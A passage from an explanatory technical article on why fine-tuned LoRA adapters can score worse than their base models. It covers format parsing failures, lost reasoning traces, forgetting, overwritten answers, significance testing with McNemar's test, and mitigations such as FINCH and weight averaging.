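The two GPT-OSS models improved in every language, including French and Japanese, so they had probably learned the answer format rather than anything about Arabic. The GPT-OSS-120B adapter scored 78.8%, beating its base model only when the base model had to answer without reasoning. When the researchers let the base model reason before choosing a digit, as it normally would, it scored 86.3%.

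None of these adapters did clearly worse than its base model overall. Haj Ahmed and colleagues computed validation loss every 50 steps but did not report the values, so we can't tell from the study how loss and accuracy moved together. The results do suggest that fine-tuning is riskier for a model that already handles the format, because the model has little room to improve and fine-tuning could make many of its correct answers wrong.

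An adapter can lose them in at least four ways, and one adapter can have several of these problems at once.

| Cause | What goes wrong | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Unparseable output | Software can't read an answer from the text | Compute accuracy on the readable answers alone |
| Lost reasoning | The model answers at once instead of working step by step | Count complete reasoning traces before and after |
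| Forgetting | An ability that the training examples didn't use gets worse | Run both models on older tasks |
| Overwritten answers | A new habit replaces right answers on questions like the training ones | Read the questions that the adapter broke |

### Unparseable output

In *Augur*, a paper from PayPal, Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026) fine-tuned five base models with the same LoRA recipe and dataset. Each model had to read about a planned product or policy change and predict which of five actions the organisation eventually took: ship it, revise it, delay it, split it by customer group, or keep it with added safeguards. They tested each model on 50 real cases, ten for each outcome, so random guessing would average 20%. Software read the chosen action from a structured field and marked the answer wrong if it couldn't read one. The p-values come from McNemar's test, explained below.

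| | Base model | With adapter | Fixed | Broken | Unreadable with adapter | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46% | 6% | 1 | 21 | 35 | 0.00001 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54% | 50% | 8 | 10 | 6 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3-32B | 56% | 62% | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0.607 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 36% | 50% | 15 | 8 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16% | 60% | 23 | 1 | 1 | 0.000003 |

Accuracy under this kind of scoring is the share of readable answers multiplied by the accuracy among them. For the Qwen3-1.7B adapter that is 30% × 20% = 6%. The adapter got just three of its 15 readable answers right, which is what guessing would give, so Khedar and colleagues are only half convincing when they call the collapse a failure to follow the output format rather than a failure of judgement. The adapter would have scored 14% if it had kept the base model's 46% accuracy on readable answers, and 20% if every answer had been readable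 but accuracy had stayed at 20%. Either problem alone would have put it far below the base model, although 15 readable answers are too few to measure the drop in accuracy well.

Adding definitions of the five actions to the prompt raised this adapter's score to 24%, half of the base model's 48% with the same prompt. The adapter still produced 17 unreadable answers, but it got 12 of the other 33 right.

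Unreadable output is enough to explain all of Qwen3-8B's small drop. The adapter was right on 25 of its 44 readable answers, or 57%, slightly above the base model's 54%. If the parser had been able to read more of the adapter's answers, the adapter might have scored a little higher than the base model overall.

Fine-tuning can also make a model depend on a particular prompt. On 11 cases, the Qwen3-32B adapter got eight right with the application's prompt and none with a generic one, where it gave answers such as "rollback" that weren't on the list of allowed answers. Of the three models compared, including its own base model, it was the best with the application's prompt and the worst with the generic one.

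Khedar and colleagues reported validation loss for the adapters. They used early stopping and restored the best checkpoint, which for Qwen3-1.7B had a held-out loss of 1.675. They don't give a held-out loss for the base model, but training loss started at 2.61, so the adapter very probably had a lower held-out loss than its base model, even though its accuracy was 40 points lower. Apart from Franklin's TinyLlama, this adapter is the closest here to a direct counterexample to premise 5. Premise 3 was also doubtful, because the held-out examples came from the same source as the training data rather than from the 50 cases.

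The loss was some warning, since 1.675 was the highest of the five. But the adapters for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B had almost identical held-out losses, 1.322 and 1.317, and one scored 44 points above its base model while the other scored four points below.

### Lost reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning between special markers before it answers. Most fine-tuning datasets pair questions with answers but leave out the reasoning. A reasoning model trained on them learns to answer immediately after the question, and its validation loss falls as it learns this.

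In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) measured the effect in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They trained LoRA adapters for three epochs on chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no reasoning trace. Every 100 steps, they tested the models on 256 questions each from chemistry, GSM8K and a programming benchmark, and averaged the results over two training seeds. They counted a trace as valid if it was complete, not empty, and separable from the answer.

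On chemistry, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped producing valid traces, while their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. A developer who checked only chemistry accuracy would have seen an improvement. On GSM8K, where step-by-step work matters more, Qwen3-8B ended with valid traces on 60% of questions and correct answers on 80%. When its trace was valid, its answer was correct 98% of the time.

Those three figures imply that responses without a valid trace were only about 53% accurate. Right answers with a valid trace made up 0.60 × 0.98, or 59%, of all answers. The remaining right answers, 21% of all answers, came from the 40% of responses without a valid trace. The gap between 98% and 53% suggests that missing traces led to many wrong answers, but it doesn't prove this, because the model may have skipped the trace more often on hard questions.

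Training software can represent a missing trace as an empty pair of markers or leave the markers out, and this choice made a surprising difference for some models. Llama-R1-8B kept valid traces on all the GSM8K questions after training with empty markers, but on 58% after training without them. Qwen3-8B did better without them, although empty markers are its default. Nemotron-7B kept nearly all its GSM8K traces either way.

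The easiest remedy is to mask the empty markers, excluding them from the loss so that training doesn't directly teach the model to write an empty trace. Masking kept valid traces common on GSM8K and the programming benchmark for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B. But Qwen3-8B's best chemistry accuracy with masking was 44–47%, compared with 55% when GPT-5-mini wrote traces for the training data. For Llama-R1-8B, masking preserved more traces but lowered GSM8K accuracy. Olmo-3-7B ended with valid traces on 22% of GSM8K questions when trained on GPT-5-mini's traces, compared with 69% with masking.

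Twist and colleagues report accuracy and trace rates in their main results, but not validation loss.

### Forgetting, and why a low rank does not prevent it

LoRA can change how a model behaves on other tasks even though the original weights stay fixed, because the model computes with the sum of those weights and the adapter's correction. For an input x to one layer, the adapter changes the output by (α/r)BAx. This change is zero when Ax = 0, but ordinary fine-tuning has no loss term that would make Ax = 0 for inputs from other tasks.

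In a rank-1 example, A is the single row (1, 0), and training used only the input (1, 0). The correction adds the same vector to the layer's output for (1, 0) and for (1, 1), which training never included, because A multiplied by either input gives 1. The rank limits how many independent directions the correction can act along, but not the size of the change or how many other inputs have a component in those directions.

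Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B on facts about 200 invented authors. LoRA raised accuracy on questions about these authors by about 29 points in both models. But it also lowered average scores on four general benchmarks by 7.4 points for Qwen and 5.3 for Llama, less than the 9.6 and 9.0 points lost under full fine-tuning.

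How much a model forgets also depends on its pretraining. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took checkpoints of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. More pretraining always made the model better before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 3% worse on AlpacaEval and 2% worse on ARC than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The researchers did not see this reversal in a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

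They explain the reversal with a two-layer linear model that learns features one at a time, strongest first. Fine-tuning moves each learned feature to the value the new task needs, but features that pretraining hasn't reached stay at zero. The loss on each task is the sum of squared errors in the features. In their two-feature example, pretraining needs the values 3 and 1, and the new task needs 4 and 3.

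| | Short pretraining | Long pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Features before fine-tuning | 3, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Pretraining loss before fine-tuning | 1 | 0 |
| Features after fine-tuning | 4, 0 | 4, 3 |
| Pretraining loss after fine-tuning | 2 | 5 |
| New-task loss after fine-tuning | 9 | 0 |

Longer pretraining produces a better base model and lower loss on the new task, but it also makes forgetting worse, because fine-tuning has more to disturb. A developer who tracks only the new task's loss would miss the forgetting.

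Springer and colleagues checked the idea on real text with small models of 15 to 90 million weights. They measured held-out perplexity on the fine-tuning data and on ordinary web text. Up to a point, higher learning rates lowered perplexity on the fine-tuning data but raised it on web text, and the increase on web text grew with the length of pretraining. These experiments compare validation loss with another loss and don't measure correctness. For OLMo-1B, the main results are benchmark scores. TinyLlama is about the same size as OLMo-1B and had a similarly long pretraining, so the same fragility may have contributed to its drop, but Franklin did not test this.

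An adapter sometimes seems to weaken the ability it was trained to improve. In *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following*, Zou (2026) tested an adapter trained to follow instructions. With the adapter, the model's IFEval score fell from 0.313 to 0.271 for individual instructions, and from 0.250 to 0.143 for prompts where it had to follow every instruction. Its score on a numerical test, which the adapter wasn't trained for, rose from 0.133 to 0.632. Zou suggests that the adapter may have learned to present answers more regularly, which would help software find the final number.

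The numerical gain is hard to dismiss, but the IFEval drop may be noise. The reported scores are exactly what a test of 28 prompts containing 48 instructions would give, which would mean the number of fully obeyed prompts fell only from seven to four. Zou repeated the experiment with other seeds and models, but summarises those runs by subtracting the IFEval gain from the numerical gain. That difference averaged 0.51 over five seeds of Qwen3-8B, but it could be that large even if IFEval scores had risen. The study reports no validation loss. It gives good reason to distrust an adapter's label, but much weaker reason to think that instruction training makes models worse at following instructions.

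### Overwritten answers

Fine-tuning can also replace right answers with wrong ones on questions close to the training task. The clearest case comes from full fine-tuning rather than an adapter. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) trained models to grade other models' answers from 1 to 5 and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They tested a 70-billion-weight model on RECON, which was built with the same procedure as the training data, and on FLASK, where people gave the grades.

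| | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| RECON (English), correlation with reference grades | 0.803 | 0.900 |
| RECON (English), mean squared error | 0.871 | 0.470 |
| FLASK (English), correlation with human grades | 0.594 | 0.440 |
| FLASK (English), mean squared error | 1.476 | 3.016 |

The measure is agreement with human graders, which isn't quite correctness, but the reversal is large. With each epoch the model gave more answers the top grade of 5. It had learned a grading habit that suited the training data but overrode the base model's better judgements. As in the Arabic study, the weaker model had less existing ability for fine-tuning to damage. An 8-billion-weight version started from a much lower correlation of 0.301 on FLASK and improved to 0.393, though its squared error got worse.

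Even an adapter that improves on its base model can fail many cases that the base model got right. Khedar and colleagues' Gemma adapter gained 14 points overall, yet it failed eight of the 18 cases that the base model had answered correctly. It predicted "keep it with added safeguards" for 32 of the 50 cases, though that was the correct answer for ten. Fine-tuning may not have caused all eight failures, because both models sampled their answers at random and the base model might have changed a few of its own answers on a second run.

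### Telling a real drop from noise

A fair test gives both models the same questions, prompts and decoding settings. The questions on which both are right or both are wrong reveal nothing about which is better, so McNemar's exact test uses only the ones that changed. Let b be the number of answers the adapter broke and c the number it fixed. If the two models were equally good, each changed answer would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven:

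p = 2 × P(X ≥ max(b, c)), where X is the number of heads in b + c tosses

Suppose an adapter breaks nine answers out of 50 and fixes two, a drop of 14 points. If breaks and fixes were equally likely, the 11 changed answers would be like 11 fair coin tosses, which have 2,048 equally likely outcomes. Nine or more heads occur in 55 + 11 + 1 = 67 of them. Doubling this to include equally uneven results in the other direction gives a p-value of 2 × 67/2,048 = 0.065, so the drop is not quite significant at the usual 5% level.

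The size of the drop doesn't determine the p-value. All the rows below show a 14-point drop on 50 questions.

| Broken | Fixed | p |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
| 15 | 8 | 0.210 |

The last row has the same counts as the Gemma adapter but in the opposite direction, which is why its 14-point gain isn't significant. With fewer than six changed answers, no result can reach the 5% level. Testing on more questions makes a drop of the same size much easier to detect. If the adapter broke 18 answers out of 100 and fixed four, the drop would still be 14 points, but p would be 0.004.

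Approximate formulas can mislead at these sample sizes. In Haj Ahmed and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS-20B fixed nine answers and broke two on French. Their approximate 95% interval for the gain, 0.6 to 13.4 points, excludes zero, but the exact test gives a p-value of 0.065, the same as in the worked example.

Some apparent drops are small enough to interpret without a statistical test. In *TURTLEAI* (Wen, Staub and Singla, 2026), a model had to write programs that reproduce drawings. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples raised Qwen2-VL-72B's score from 11.8% to 35.3% on 102 classroom tasks. On hand-drawn versions of the same tasks, its score fell from 7.8% to 6.9%, or from eight correct answers to seven. This suggests that the improvement didn't carry over to hand-drawn images.

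McNemar's test evaluates a single adapter. A developer who wants to know whether the fine-tuning recipe does harm has to train several adapters with different random seeds. For example, five adapters with drops of 14, 4, 9, −2 and 10 points have an average drop of 7 points, with a standard error of 2.8. With only five seeds, the average has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, but this average is only 2.5 standard errors from zero. Someone who had stopped after the first seed would have reported a drop of 14 points, twice the average.

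Decoding also adds noise. Khedar and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 in two sessions under nominally identical conditions and got scores of 68% and 80%. Greedy decoding removes most of this variation. If the real application samples its answers, the developer can draw several answers per question from both models and compare the average scores.

A test that gives both models the same prompt can still be unfair, because the adapter learned the required format in training and the base model has only the prompt. Adding definitions of the five actions to the prompt raised the untuned Llama-3-8B from 16% to 36% and cut the adapter's lead from 44 points to 32. A fair test gives the base model a prompt that explains the format, and lets it reason if the application allows that.

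### Limiting the change to the base model

The simplest way to reduce forgetting is to train with a smaller learning rate, but the model then learns less of the new task. Prashant and colleagues propose changing the rate during training instead. For plain gradient descent, they prove that one training step can raise the loss on old tasks by at most

C₁η√L + C₂η²L

Here η is the learning rate, L is the current training loss, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. The bound is largest when the loss is high, which is usually at the start, when the form of the reference answers is still new to the model. Their method, FINCH, keeps the main term roughly constant by setting the rate to

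η = η₀ / √L̄

up to a fixed maximum, where L̄ is a running average of recent training losses and η₀ is a setting that the developer tunes. When the loss falls from 4 nats to 1, the learning rate doubles. This is the reverse of common practice, which lowers the rate as training goes on.

The table shows their results for the invented authors. The general score is the average change, in percentage points, across HellaSwag, WinoGrande, IFEval and MMLU.

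| | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, general | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Llama-3-8B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| Penalty for moving from base weights | 83.5% | −5.4 | 82.8% | −6.4 |
| Averaging with base weights | 82.5% | −15.7 | 80.8% | −20.2 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
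| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

FINCH learned as much as ordinary fine-tuning and forgot far less. Over three tasks and two models, its losses on general benchmarks totaled 3.9 points, compared with 61.9 for ordinary fine-tuning. Gains on some benchmarks offset losses on others in these totals, and Llama-3-8B still lost 4.2 points on HellaSwag with FINCH. FINCH also made Qwen3-4B's stated confidence less well calibrated, though by less than ordinary fine-tuning did. The largest model tested had 8 billion weights. The experiments tested FINCH and LoRA only separately, so they don't show how well FINCH would work with an adapter. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, which rescales gradients, so the evidence for FINCH is more experimental than theoretical.

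The penalty in the fourth row adds λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training loss, where θ₀ is the base model's weights, θ is the current weights, and λ is the penalty's strength. It cut forgetting by 44% for Qwen and 29% for Llama, with almost no reduction in how well they learned the new facts. A stronger penalty would reduce forgetting further, but the model would learn less from fine-tuning. Springer's linear model shows this trade-off. With long pretraining and λ = 1, fine-tuning moves each feature only halfway, to 3.5 and 2. The penalty therefore lowers the pretraining loss after fine-tuning from 5 to 1.25, but raises the loss on the new task from 0 to 1.25.

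Averaging uses the weights (1 − s)θ₀ + sθ₁, where θ₁ is the fine-tuned model and s lies between 0 and 1. It did worst of all the methods, with a 50-point drop on IFEval for Llama. This is surprising because s = 1 gives the fine-tuned model itself, so averaging should do no worse than ordinary fine-tuning. One possible reason is that Prashant and colleagues chose each method's settings by performance on the new task, which could have favored heavy training before the averaging. The result is a reason not to assume that averaging is safe, but it is weak evidence that averaging can't work with settings chosen to protect old abilities.

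Averaging is easy to try with LoRA. Multiplying the correction BA by s gives exactly a weighted average of the base and adapted weights, so a developer can test s = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 without training again. Choosing s requires measuring task correctness on both new and old questions, because validation loss on the new data would usually favor a value close to 1.

A different approach is to train on the model's own correct answers. The developer samples several answers to each training question from the base model, discards those that fail a check, and fine-tunes on the rest. The base model already gives these answers a fairly high probability, so little of the training goes toward learning their form, and it is less likely to disrupt other abilities. Two earlier results are consistent with this explanation. Huang and colleagues' training solutions worked much better when Qwen3-8B had written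 their style tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation prevented most of the forgetting. Neither experiment isolates the effect of training only on the model's own correct answers.

The method can't teach what the base model almost never gets right. With eight samples per question, the model produces at least one correct answer for 99.9% of the questions it gets right 60% of the time, but for only 15% of those it gets right 2% of the time. The other 85% drop out of the training set. Prashant and colleagues raise a similar objection to training on a model's own outputs, and add that generating and scoring them is expensive. For new facts, such as those about the invented authors, the base model would produce almost no correct answers.

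Removing an adapter restores the base model exactly, so an application can use the adapter only for requests where it has proved better. Full fine-tuning allows this only if the developer keeps a second full copy of the model. Using the adapter selectively limits forgetting to the requests that use it, but this depends on sorting requests correctly and doesn't prevent the adapter from overwriting correct answers within its own task.
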